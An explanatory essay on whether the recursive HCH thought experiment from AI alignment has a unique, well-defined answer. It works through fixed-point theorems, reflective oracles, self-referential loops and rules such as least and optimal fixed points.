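# Whether recursive human deliberation in HCH has a well-defined right answer

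## What HCH is and what it would mean for its answer to be well defined

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about what a person would conclude if they could think about a question for as long as they liked. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), named it and gave it its usual definition. The definition is circular, like the acronym, and a circular definition may describe nothing, or several things at once. Even if this one describes exactly one set of answers, those answers may be bad.

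Suppose a man called Hugh wants to know how long tomorrow's flight will take. He has an hour to think and a machine that answers questions. The length of the flight depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, so he asks the machine about each and combines the replies. Each reply is what Hugh would have said if he had started with that question, an hour and the same machine. The Hugh who gets the question about the crew may therefore split it again and ask about each crew member, and the Hughs who get those questions may split them further. No single Hugh works for more than an hour. The definition stipulates that the machine replies instantly, so the Hugh at the top gets the results of all that work without waiting.

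### From "considered judgment" to HCH

Christiano's earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, sets out nearly the same idea as HCH under another name. Christiano wanted a function J that returned the "right" answer to any question, since a machine could then compute J("What should the machine do?") and do that. It is far from clear what a right answer is, so he defined a substitute. A person receives a question Q as a computer file of at most one gigabyte and has a few days to write an answer file. They can write programs, run experiments, consult a friend, and call J on any question. Their answers make up a new function, R[J], which should be at least as good as J because the person had J to work with. If R[J] is the same function as J, further reflection changes nothing, and the person has reached what Christiano calls a reflective equilibrium. He holds the person and their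 surroundings fixed, so the same few days repeat with only the question and the function J changed.

The name HCH dates from a post of 29 January 2016, which Christiano republished on the AI Alignment Forum on 25 November 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. He describes HCH as the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledges "plenty of problems". In another version of the post, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, it is described as "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

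### Two ways to read the definition

Some notation makes the circularity easier to handle. Let an assignment M be a rule that gives every question a probability distribution over answers. (Probabilities come in because Hugh is free to toss a coin.) Write H^M(Q) for the distribution over Hugh's answers to Q when his machine answers according to M. An assignment is a fixed point if

M(Q) = H^M(Q) for every question Q.

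This is Christiano's J = R[J] in different notation. The condition covers all questions together because Hugh's answer about the flight depends on M's answers about the weather and the crew, which depend on other answers in turn. Think of M as a book that answers every question. It is a fixed point if Hugh, taking the questions one at a time and looking up whatever he likes in the book, would give the same answers the book already contains.

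The second reading builds HCH from the bottom. HCH_0(Q) is Hugh's answer to Q without a machine. HCH_1(Q) is his answer when his machine gives the answers of HCH_0, and in general HCH_(n+1)(Q) is his answer when he consults HCH_n. We call HCH_n(Q) the depth-n answer.

Chess is another of Christiano's examples. Hugh wants to know whether white can force a win from some position. He looks at every legal move and asks the machine about the position that results. On white's turn he says yes if at least one of those positions is a win for white; on black's turn he says yes only if all of them are. Suppose that without help he can recognise a checkmate on the board and says no to everything else. If white's quickest forced win takes nine moves, counting both sides, then HCH_0 to HCH_8 answer no, while HCH_9 and every deeper level answer yes. The answer has settled, meaning that it stops changing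 from some finite depth onward.

The recursion does not end for every question. Richard Kennaway raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of him must do so too, and so must the next, but if he does not ask the machine, it sits unused. Vaniver, another commenter, replied that this problem defeats some strategies but not others. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, he builds "an infinite tower that never does any work", but if he answers what he can and otherwise splits the question into simpler ones, each copy has something different to do. Kennaway's dilemma therefore applies when the same question keeps coming back, but not to well-founded questions, which are those from which no endless chain of further questions can start.

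### Why a training method needs the answer to exist

HCH matters in practice because people are trying to build something like it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a method called iterated amplification for tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge unaided, such as setting economic policy. A person H answers a question with the help of a model X. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of such rounds H writes a final answer. X then learns to predict the answers H would give with this help, and the cycle repeats with the improved X. At the start X's replies are random, so H is in effect working alone. X learns to answer easy questions first, which lets H answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those next. If all goes well, X ends up approximating "an exponentially large team of copies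 of H".

Throughout this process, X's target keeps changing, because every improvement in X also improves the answers of the person who consults it. The target stops changing when X already answers as H would with X's help, which is the fixed-point condition again. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering with access to a model M, and says that training M to imitate Amp(M) leads in the limit to the fixed point of Amp, which is HCH. The limit assumes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. For Hubinger, whether the training objective is safe then depends on whether HCH is safe.

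But there may not be exactly one fixed point. If there are two, a model at either one matches its target exactly, so training doesn't push it towards the other, even if the other is far better. Iterated amplification also has no external score for choosing between them. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, improves through a similar cycle, but its games have winners. In iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues say, the objective is only implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of X. Vladimir Slepnev raised the problem in the comments on the HCH post, asking whether an approximation would lead to the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that, unless the questions are well-founded, HCH has a class of solutions even once the person is specified. He said that if one of them is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out.

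Another difficulty is that the fixed-point condition covers every question, but a model trains on some chosen distribution of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that this distribution has to be broad enough to include all the subquestions that come up along the way. Christiano had already described a version of this problem in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A predictor that answers 99.999% of random questions correctly may be useless, because nearly all random questions are gibberish and it could still be wrong about every question that makes sense. He proposed having the predictor generate its own practice questions, of the kind people actually ask it.

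The 2018 post also defines buildable versions of HCH. For a prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. Two similar definitions replace P with a reinforcement learner or a prediction market. Christiano warns against confusing HCH^P with P's prediction of HCH. That prediction would generally be more accurate but is harder to implement. The buildable versions are also circular, so the same doubts about existence and uniqueness apply to them.

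HCH provides a standard for the trained model's answers. It does not imply that the model contains a tree of copies of Hugh. Splitting questions is a way to produce training data, and the model may reach its answers quite differently. Alex Zhu calls the relationship between HCH and the trained agents "confusing and very commonly misunderstood" in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), an explanation of Christiano's programme that Christiano broadly endorsed. Zhu says that no agent in the process ever thinks like an HCH.

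### A family of definitions

Rafael Harth, also commenting on Christiano's post, observed that HCH is a family, with one member for each choice of a human h and a thinking time t. Both choices matter, and sources differ on the thinking time. The considered-judgment essay allows a few days per question, while *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives each worker 15 minutes. Slepnev asked Christiano what a limited version could do with ten levels of people, each given one day and ten queries. That is a depth-9 answer in the notation above. The full tree holds about 1.1 billion Hughs, who together think for about three million years. Christiano guessed that this could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic.

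His guess was conditional on the Hughs being able to send each other pointers. The format of the messages is therefore a third choice, and it separates weak HCH from strong HCH. In weak HCH, which the 2018 post describes, people exchange only ordinary finite messages. This limits the size of the inputs they can handle, since nobody can give Hugh a list of a million items to sort if he has to read the whole list to receive it. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers, which are labels for stored text of any size that the recipient can open or pass along unread. A pointer can also refer to another agent, so Hugh can go back to a copy he consulted earlier and ask a follow-up question. Zhu reports that most people use "HCH" to mean weak HCH, while Christiano uses it to mean strong HCH.

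Replacing Hugh with a computer program shows how much the format matters. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger models the person as a polynomial-time algorithm, which roughly means that its running time grows only moderately as questions get longer. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows that weak HCH reaches EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Strong HCH reaches R, which is every problem that a computer can decide at all. A version of HCH counts as reaching a class only if the person has some strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer to problems in that class. The strategy must therefore rule out a second, wrong fixed point on those problems. Real people may not have such strategies for the questions they care about.

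Accounts of strong HCH differ on a detail that affects whether the notation still works. Zhu gives the agents a shared memory that all of them can read and write. Ought prefers pointers to things that never change, so a follow-up question creates a new version of an agent and leaves the old one unchanged. Ought's version is safer here because if one Hugh can alter what another will read, the answer to a question may depend on when somebody asks it, and M is no longer a rule from questions to answers. With Ought's pointers, everything a message points to can count as part of the question, and the fixed-point condition still holds.

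### Four separate questions

Fix the person, the thinking time and the message format. To ask whether HCH is "well defined" is then still to ask several things.

1. Does any fixed point exist, that is, at least one M with M(Q) = H^M(Q) for every Q?
2. Is there only one?
3. Does the depth-n answer to Q settle at some finite n?
4. Is the answer correct?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Christiano derives existence in one line of *Implementing our considered judgment*, using Brouwer's fixed point theorem, provided that the answers may be random. The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not limit how many there are. Even if there is only one, adding levels may not lead Hugh to it. The depth-n answers might converge to a limit without ever reaching it, or they might oscillate forever. The implications can also fail in the other direction, since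 an answer may settle as levels build up from Hugh alone while another fixed point gives a different answer to the same question.

The second question can also be asked about particular answers. Two fixed points can agree about every flight but disagree about ethics. The answers about flights are then determinate, meaning that the definition fixes them uniquely, but the answers about ethics are not.

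HCH's answer can be well defined and still be false. Christiano gives the example of "Exactly how much does Mars weigh?", which no amount of consultation will get right if Hugh lacks the information and cannot collect it in the time he has. This is a mild problem, because a sensible Hugh would notice his ignorance and recommend a measurement. Christiano also describes a worse case, in which a four-year-old consults copies of himself about political economy. The child's answer might settle at once, but it would probably be no better than his first reaction.

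## Whether any consistent set of answers exists

A phrase can be clear and still describe nothing, as with "the number that is one greater than itself." Christiano argues in one sentence of *Implementing our considered judgment* that the definition of HCH avoids this problem. He applies Brouwer's fixed point theorem to the map J → R[J], which turns the machine's answers into Hugh's. A considered judgment is any J that this map leaves unchanged.

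The essay dates from 2 February 2016 at the latest, when Christiano last updated *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index of his posts that includes it. He does not spell out why the theorem applies, which matters because some versions of HCH don't meet its conditions.

### Why Brouwer's theorem applies

The theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a set into itself, provided the set is non-empty, compact, convex and finite-dimensional. Compact means that the set is bounded and includes its edges. Convex means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In one dimension, the map's graph is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side. The curve must meet the diagonal where output equals input, and any point where they meet gives a fixed point.

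For HCH, the points of the set are assignments, and the gigabyte limit on files keeps the number of dimensions finite. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the number of possible files, N, is about 2^(8,000,000,000). An assignment M is a table with N rows for the questions and N columns for the answers, and the entry M(a|q) is the probability of answer a to question q.

Without a size limit, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the question is "Name a whole number", and Hugh asks the machine and adds one to its reply. If his answers had the same distribution as the machine's, the probability of 0 would have to be zero, because adding one never produces 0. The probability of 1 would equal the probability of 0, and so on, so every number would have probability zero. Probabilities must sum to one, so no such distribution exists. With the gigabyte limit, Hugh eventually reaches the largest number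 he can write down. If he repeats that number when he hears it, always giving it is a consistent answer, though not a sensible one. Christiano's argument therefore covers weak HCH as long as a time limit caps the length of messages. Strong HCH needs a different argument because its pointers can refer to text of any size.

Allowing random answers makes the set of assignments convex, because the average of any two tables of probabilities is another table whose rows each add up to one. If every question had to have a single definite answer, the assignments would be isolated points. The set is also compact, because every entry lies between 0 and 1 inclusive.

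Continuity comes from a limit on how often Hugh consults the machine. Suppose he does so at most k times, and the machine draws each reply afresh from M. In one possible session he asks q₁ and hears a₁, asks q₂ and hears a₂, and so on, and then writes the answer A. The probability of that session is

c × M(a₁|q₁) × M(a₂|q₂) × … × M(a_k|q_k),

where c collects the probabilities of Hugh's own choices. Adding up all the sessions that end in A gives the probability that he answers A. The total is a polynomial in the entries of M, and polynomials are continuous. In fact, if no row of the table shifts by more than ε, Hugh's answers shift by at most kε. Christiano lets Hugh call J as often as he likes, but a few days on a real computer still impose a limit. At ten billion calls a second, three days allow about 2.6 quadrillion calls.

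Without a limit on consultations, there may be no fixed point, even with random answers. Suppose Hugh asks the machine the same yes-or-no question 101 times and then says the opposite of the majority. If the machine says yes half the time, so does Hugh. If it says yes 55% of the time, he says yes only about 16% of the time. His probability of yes falls steeply but continuously as the machine's rises, and the two are equal at one half. If he could instead ask infinitely often, he would learn the machine's probability of yes exactly. He could then say yes if it is at most one half and no otherwise, so his own probability would jump from 1 to 0 and never equal the machine's.

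None of these conditions requires Hugh to be sensible. A four-year-old has a considered judgment in this sense too.

### The contrarian

The simplest version of that Hugh gets a yes-or-no question Q, asks the machine Q once and gives the opposite answer. If the machine always gives the same answer to Q, Hugh always gives the other one, so no assignment that gives Q a definite answer can be a fixed point.

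If the machine instead says yes with probability p, Hugh says yes with probability 1 − p, so the fixed-point condition is p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. Exactly one consistent distribution therefore exists for this question, but it is a coin flip. The result is the same whether Q is "Is Paris in France?" or "Is Paris in Spain?", so consulting the machine reveals nothing about Paris. Christiano mentions a similar case in the essay, where a predictor that has to predict what it will not predict "will just output a uniform distribution".

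Even an honest Hugh can end up in this position. Suppose the question is "Will your answer to this question be no?" and he may only say yes or no. He asks the machine what he will say. If it replies "no", the truthful answer seems to be yes, and if it replies "yes", the truthful answer seems to be no. In Christiano's set-up, Hugh can write a whole file, so he could explain that neither answer would be true, and then the machine would not need to be random. The coin flip may therefore be partly due to the answer format and Hugh's chosen strategy.

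A random answer can still carry information. Suppose Hugh contradicts the machine with probability c, and otherwise works out the question and correctly says yes. Then the probability p that the machine says yes satisfies p = c(1 − p) + (1 − c), which gives p = 1/(1 + c). If Hugh contradicts the machine one time in ten, it says yes about 91% of the time, and anyone who asks it repeatedly can tell which answer is more likely. The two answers are equally likely only when c = 1.

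Some situations also call for a coin flip. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. A player whose choice the other can predict will lose, so each should choose at random with equal odds. That pair of strategies is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

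### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider players that are computer programs with access to each other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither finishes. If both could predict each other perfectly, there would be a contradiction, because one of them would always do better by switching.

The proposed remedy is an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query to find out whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself flip coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer 1 if the true probability is greater than p and 0 if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds. A reflective oracle is one that obeys these rules for every program that is sure to finish and return 0 or 1.

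The contrarian becomes a program that asks the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the reply. If it returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would have to answer 1, and the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would have to answer 0, and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program must return 1 exactly half the time, and the rules then let the oracle randomise. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this query 0 or 1 with equal probability.

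Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the Hugh who can ask infinitely often, because comparing a probability with a threshold creates a jump. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation for maps that send each point to a set of points. It guarantees that some point belongs to the set it is sent to, provided that the sets are non-empty, closed and convex and that the map's graph contains all its limit points. In the picture of the square, allowing randomisation at a tie fills in the jump with a vertical line from 1 down to 0, which the diagonal must cross.

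The proof uses a map that updates two lists: each program's probability of returning 1, and the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query. The map sets the oracle's answers to 1 or 0 according to the first list, allowing any value at a tie. It updates each program's probability by looking one step ahead in its run. If that step is a coin toss, for example, the new value is the average over the two outcomes, and if it is a query, the average is weighted by the probabilities in the second list. When an update can leave both lists unchanged, the oracle they describe is reflective. Because there are infinitely many programs, the proof needs Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to show that such lists exist.

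### Putting a time limit on the oracle

A full reflective oracle is much more powerful than the machine in HCH needs to be, because a single query can give the result of any computation that finishes, however long it takes. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, instead models HCH as a person with a bounded reflective oracle. He uses the model to compare HCH with logical induction, a theory of how beliefs should improve with further thought.

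Under the definition in the post *bounded oracle induction*, the oracle has to be right about a program only if the program keeps to a time limit and queries the oracle only about programs with the same limit. Its answers about other programs can be arbitrary. In Demski's model, HCH is a computation that starts by simulating Hugh with such an oracle, which this Hugh uses only to consult further simulations of himself. The time limit corresponds to Hugh's hour. HCH can also run programs that use the oracle, since Hugh can carry out a program's steps by hand and pass each query to another Hugh.

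The limit has to be chosen carefully, because one natural rule, described in another Alignment Forum post, *resource limited reflective oracles*, fails. Under this rule, a query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about any program whose running time is polynomial in n. But a program can run a huge computation for n steps and, if it hasn't finished, ask the oracle what the same program would return for 2^n. Writing down 2^n takes only about n steps, so every program in the chain stays within its own limit, yet each has exponentially more time than the one before. Eventually one finishes the computation, and the answer passes back up the chain. The post's remedy is to forbid a program from asking about one with a larger budget than its own. HCH already meets this condition if every Hugh gets one hour.

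The budgets may stay equal, though, so two programs can still consult each other and a contrarian can still ask about himself, and so a bounded oracle needs a fixed-point argument too. If the budget had to shrink with every query, the recursion would end.

With a time limit, there are only finitely many possible queries, and the post concludes from this that an equilibrium exists and that the oracle is computable. A commenter objected that the existence proof wasn't yet rigorous, but expected it to work. Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved a theorem that seems to fill the gap. It covers any finite set of queries whose programs ask only about queries in the set and make a limited number of calls. Stopping every program at its time limit, whatever the oracle replies, should be enough to meet these conditions.

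The proof turns the queries into a game. If there are n queries and no program makes more than B calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium supplies the oracle's answers. For the contrarian program alone, the game has three players. The first plays 1 with probability x, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second is a copy of the first, and the third plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy, with payoffs that force the copy to play 1 with probability x too. The first player earns 1/2 by playing 0. By playing 1, they earn 1 if the copy plays 0 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, the first player would do better by always playing 1, and if x were above 1/2, by always playing 0, so the only equilibrium is x = 1/2.

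Demski's model gives Hugh somewhat more power than the definition of HCH, in which the machine returns one sampled answer at a time. With a reflective oracle, he can measure his own probability of saying yes, using a binary search that Wyeth and colleagues describe. He asks whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to a range about a thousandth wide. To get a typical error that small from sampled answers, he would need about 250,000 of them if the probability is near one half. This extra power doesn't affect whether a consistent set of answers exists, because the rule about ties handles the jumps it introduces.

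### Finding the fixed point

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show where it is. For a small enough table, a computer could try every assignment on a fine grid and keep one that Hugh nearly reproduces. But the number of rows in Christiano's table has 2.4 billion digits, so nobody will ever write the table out, let alone search for the right assignment.

Full reflective oracles looked even harder to compute, because Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof gives no method for constructing one and there are infinitely many queries to answer. Wyeth and colleagues nevertheless show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right values, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their result extends a 2016 result by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein from programs with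 two possible outputs to programs with any finite number.

The algorithm puts all the queries in order. At stage k it has provisional answers to the first k of them, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether the answers break any of the rules. If they don't, it adds the next query and rounds more finely. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. There are finitely many options at each stage, and a reflective oracle exists, so some path through the options never fails. The algorithm therefore revises each stage only finitely many times. This improves on a bare existence proof, but it is not much use to someone who needs an answer by a deadline, because they can't tell when the revisions have stopped.

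Christiano's own method trains a predictor. In the first version he describes, the system keeps a log of questions and answers and normally replies to a question by predicting what would come next in the log. One time in a hundred, it also gives Hugh a training question. Hugh consults the current predictor while he works, and his answer goes into the log. If the predictor is perfect, its answers have the same distribution as Hugh's, so J = R[J].

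The existence theorem matters here because a perfect predictor can't exist without a fixed point. Any predictor that gives definite answers will be wrong about the contrarian, so a perfect one has to randomise, and Christiano assumes a source of randomness that the predictor cannot foresee. But assuming a perfect predictor also means assuming that training has already found a fixed point, and the theorem is no evidence that it will.

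A nearly perfect predictor is not necessarily close to a fixed point. Suppose Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, except that one time in a thousand he works the question out and says yes. If p is the probability that the machine says yes, the fixed-point condition is p = 0.999p + 0.001. Its only solution is p = 1, so HCH always says yes. A predictor that always says no would be wrong about Hugh only once in a thousand questions, because he repeats its answer the rest of the time. It would look excellent by the usual measures, even though its answer is the opposite of the only consistent one.

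### What existence leaves open

That example had a single right answer, although training could miss it. If Hugh drops his one-in-a-thousand check and just repeats what he hears, the condition becomes p = p, which every probability from 0 to 1 satisfies. Brouwer's theorem still applies to this Hugh, but it gives no reason to prefer one probability over another. Christiano gives a more alarming example, in which the answer to every question is a virus that makes Hugh reply with the same virus.

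Reflective oracles also allow more than one consistent set of answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. If two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, one reflective oracle has them both keep left, another has them both keep right, and a third has each of them choose at random. The answers are even less constrained for programs that never finish, such as a tower of Hughs who each pass the question on unchanged. Wyeth and colleagues note that a reflective oracle can treat such a program as having any distribution of outputs.

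Their theory also assumes that all the players consult the same oracle, which they find hard to justify for people in the real world. In HCH this sharing is part of the definition, since every copy of Hugh uses the same machine. But if several machines would satisfy the definition, it does not determine which one the copies share.

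## Why there can be many consistent sets of answers

Vladimir Slepnev asked whether an approximation of HCH would lead to the right fixed point, and gave examples of wrong ones. HCH could return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its reader into writing the same text. Or it could be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. That belief could persist without brainwashing. If Hugh trusts the machine more than himself, he may accept its answer that there is a proof he could never follow, and give the same answer to whoever asked him.

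Christiano replied that HCH isn't uniquely defined unless the questions are well-founded. Taken literally, this is a little too strong. The contrarian Hugh is also in an endless loop, yet the coin flip is his only consistent distribution. Loops allow several solutions but don't guarantee them, and whether there are several depends largely on what Hugh does with the replies he gets.

### Loops with many solutions, and with one

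The simplest loop that allows many consistent answers is the relay, in which Hugh asks the machine the question he was given and repeats its reply. Consistency then requires only that p = p, which is true for any probability p. This happens even with a question as easy as "Is Paris in France?", because Hugh never uses what he knows.

A loop can also run through two questions. Suppose Smith and Jones each either always tell the truth or always lie, and each says that the other is honest. When someone asks Hugh about Smith, he asks the machine about Jones and gives the same verdict, since only an honest man would truthfully call Smith honest. When someone asks him about Jones, he asks about Smith. Let a be the probability that the machine calls Smith honest, and b the probability that it calls Jones honest. The conditions are

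a = b and b = a.

The solutions are all the pairs in which a and b are equal. Both men may be honest, both may be liars, or the machine may give both the same intermediate probability of being honest. If each man instead calls the other a liar, the conditions become a = 1 − b and b = 1 − a. These are equivalent, so there are again infinitely many solutions. In the two solutions with definite answers, one man is honest and the other is a liar, but the conditions don't determine which. If Smith calls Jones honest and Jones calls Smith a liar, the conditions are b = a and a = 1 − b, so both probabilities must be 1/2, as in the contrarian example.

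An occasional check can remove the ambiguity, as it did when Hugh worked out one answer in a thousand for himself. Suppose that both men are honest, that each vouches for the other, and that one time in twenty Hugh ignores the machine and learns from their records that they are honest. Then a = 0.05 + 0.95b and b = 0.05 + 0.95a, and the only solution is a = b = 1.

This stops working if Hugh tries to be more careful with the machine's replies. Suppose he asks about the other man three times and goes with the majority. Without any check of the records, the conditions are a = 3b² − 2b³ and b = 3a² − 2a³, which have exactly three solutions: a and b are both 0, both 1/2 or both 1. Now add the check back in, and let y be the probability that the machine calls either man a liar. It has to satisfy

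y = 0.95(3y² − 2y³).

The solution y = 0 is correct, but y ≈ 0.56 and y ≈ 0.94 are also solutions. The machine can therefore label two honest men liars 94% of the time and still be consistent with a Hugh who regularly finds out the truth, because the majority vote outweighs his occasional discoveries. The wrong solutions disappear only if he checks the records more than one time in nine.

Other loops are useful. Suppose the question is "Which two numbers from 2 to 100 multiply to 8,633?" Hugh asks the machine the same question and multiplies the two numbers it gives him. If the product is right, he answers with that pair. If not, he answers with the next pair on a list of all 4,950 possible pairs, going back to the top when he reaches the end. Because Hugh moves on from every wrong pair and stays with the right one, no wrong pair can have any probability at a fixed point, and the only fixed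 point is 89 and 97. Requiring a fixed point therefore finds the two numbers, even though Hugh does only one multiplication.

But any answer that Hugh will repeat satisfies the condition. In this example he repeats only correct answers, because he checks them by arithmetic. If some text would make him copy it without checking, that text is a second fixed point.

### The virus

The self-copying virus in the considered-judgment essay, which Christiano calls V, is such a text. He thought V was unlikely to be the answer to every question, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't respond to those with a complicated virus. If Hugh answers "What is two plus two?" without consulting anybody, his answer is the same in every fixed point. The same is true of any question he answers using only the replies to such questions. Christiano also doubted whether any text has such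 power over its reader.

Hugh's direct answers limit how far V can spread, but they don't exclude it. The machine can give V as the answer to every question in a group, and sensible answers everywhere else, if each question in the group leads Hugh to consult the machine about at least one other question in it. The questions about Smith and Jones form such a group. Broad questions about politics or ethics might form a much larger one, since Hugh can't answer them directly and they tend to lead back to each other.

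Nor does V have to work every time. Christiano pointed out that harmful effects might spread through a network of related questions without copying themselves perfectly. A simple model, borrowed from the spread of disease, gives an idea of how imperfect they could be. Suppose Hugh consults ten questions in the group each time, and each reply contains the virus with probability v. An infected reply takes him over with probability s, independently of the others. He escapes only if all ten replies fail to infect him, so

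v = 1 − (1 − sv)¹⁰.

A machine with no infected answers, v = 0, always satisfies this. If s is at most one in ten, there is no other solution. But if s is one in five, v ≈ 0.84 is also a solution, so a text that persuades Hugh only one time in five can fill 84% of the answers.

### Whether scrutiny removes errors

Christiano hoped that Hugh could examine his own reasoning in enough detail to catch every plausible failure of this kind. He compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where an error-correcting step helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. His intuition was that a careful person could remove errors faster than they arise. In the disease model, this means getting s below one in ten, which Hugh might well manage if he treats surprising or manipulative replies with suspicion.

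A reliable system can be built from unreliable parts if the parts don't fail too often. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a circuit can stay reliable if it computes each result three times and takes the majority, even though the components that take the majority sometimes fail too. His proof needed each component to fail less than 0.73% of the time. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives exact limits for tree-shaped circuits whose components have an odd number of inputs. With three inputs the limit is one failure in six, which Hajek and Weller had already established, and with five it is 7 in 30. A long chain of reasoning could therefore be dependable even if its individual steps failed fairly often.

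These circuits have no feedback, however. Correct inputs enter at the bottom, and majority votes preserve them on the way up. A loop has no bottom where correct inputs can enter, and majority votes preserve wrong answers just as well as right ones. In von Neumann's formula, if each component fails 1% of the time, an error rate of about 1.03% reproduces itself, but by symmetry so does one of 98.97%. Redundancy keeps the answers close to whichever solution they started near.

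The theorem also assumes that components fail independently, but the Hughs are all copies of the same man. Christiano discusses this problem in *universality and security amplification*, using himself as the example. If a clever argument could persuade one copy of Paul to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

A further difficulty is that Hugh has only an hour, so he has to delegate most of his scrutiny to the machine. He asks it, for example, whether an argument is sound or a source is trustworthy. Its replies belong to the same fixed point as the answers he is checking, so in a bad fixed point the machine can reply that everything is fine. Only the checks Hugh carries out himself, like multiplying 89 by 97, are independent of the fixed point.

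Christiano's remedy in *universality and security amplification* relies less on vigilance. The group would split each question into pieces too simple to contain a successful attack, so that no Hugh ever reads anything dangerous. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up when a well-meaning person picks questions at random. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ such questions would contain no attack on a careful person, and "pretty unsafe" assuming it for 10³⁰. The lower figure could feasibly be tested. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he guessed that deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling.

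The drawback is that the group loses any skill that can't be split into pieces. For example, nobody translating a French sentence would be allowed to see the whole sentence, and the group might end up only looking words up in a dictionary. Christiano leaves open whether people under this restriction could still answer hard questions by working together. He also warns that a group of well-behaved individuals may still favour harmful patterns that are good at spreading. But if every piece were simpler than the question it came from, no question could lead back to itself, and the loops that V depends on would disappear.

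### Rules for choosing a solution

Another option is to accept that there are several fixed points and add a rule that picks one. Computer scientists have had to do this for programs that call themselves. Tzameret (2000), in *Fixpoints*, a set of notes on a lecture by Nachum Dershowitz, gives a short example:

f(x, y) = y + 1 if x = y, and otherwise f(x, f(x − 1, y + 1)).

To find f(3, 1), the program first finds f(2, 2) = 3 and then f(3, 3) = 4. To find f(1, 4), it needs f(0, 5), which needs f(−1, 6), and so on without end. The equation doesn't determine f(1, 4) either, since one function that satisfies it gives 2 and another gives 3, though both give f(3, 1) = 4.

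The usual choice is the least fixed point, which leaves f(1, 4) undefined. The construction starts with a function that is undefined everywhere and applies the definition repeatedly. Each round fills in some values without changing existing ones. For HCH, this means starting with a machine that never replies. In the first round, Hugh answers the questions that he can answer without it. In each later round, he also answers those that depend only on questions already answered. Every well-founded question eventually gets an answer, while the relay and the questions about Smith and Jones stay blank.

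This rule is hard to call arbitrary, because there can be only one least fixed point. It includes an answer only if the answer rests on what Hugh worked out himself, which excludes any virus that he wouldn't have written anyway. As Tzameret notes, the least fixed point is also computable. However, the construction assumes that Hugh waits for the machine to reply. If he gives up after ten minutes of silence and writes down a guess, a reply in a later round may change his answer, so the rounds no longer only fill in blanks. The rule also discards good answers. Hugh can't multiply two numbers that he never receives, so the factors of 8,633 stay blank even though only one answer is consistent.

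Zohar Manna and Adi Shamir wanted to keep answers like that. In *The optimal approach to recursive programs* (1977), they propose an "optimal fixedpoint" that extracts as much valuable information from a program as possible. *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator*, in which Charguéraud develops the theory for computer-checked proofs, calls two partial solutions consistent if they agree wherever both give an answer. A solution is generally consistent if it is consistent with every other solution, and the optimal fixed point is the generally consistent solution that answers the most questions. Manna and Shamir proved that this solution always exists. It includes 89 and 97, because no other solution gives a different pair, and it leaves the relay blank, because every possible answer there is contradicted by another solution.

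Charguéraud describes the optimal fixed point as the most anyone can get from the equation "without making arbitrary choices". It is more cautious than keeping whatever all the complete solutions agree on. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether Smith and Jones are alike, and he asks the machine about each man and compares the replies. If every question must have one definite answer, the answer in every complete solution is that they are alike. The optimal fixed point still leaves the question unanswered, because it contains no answers about the two men for Hugh to compare.

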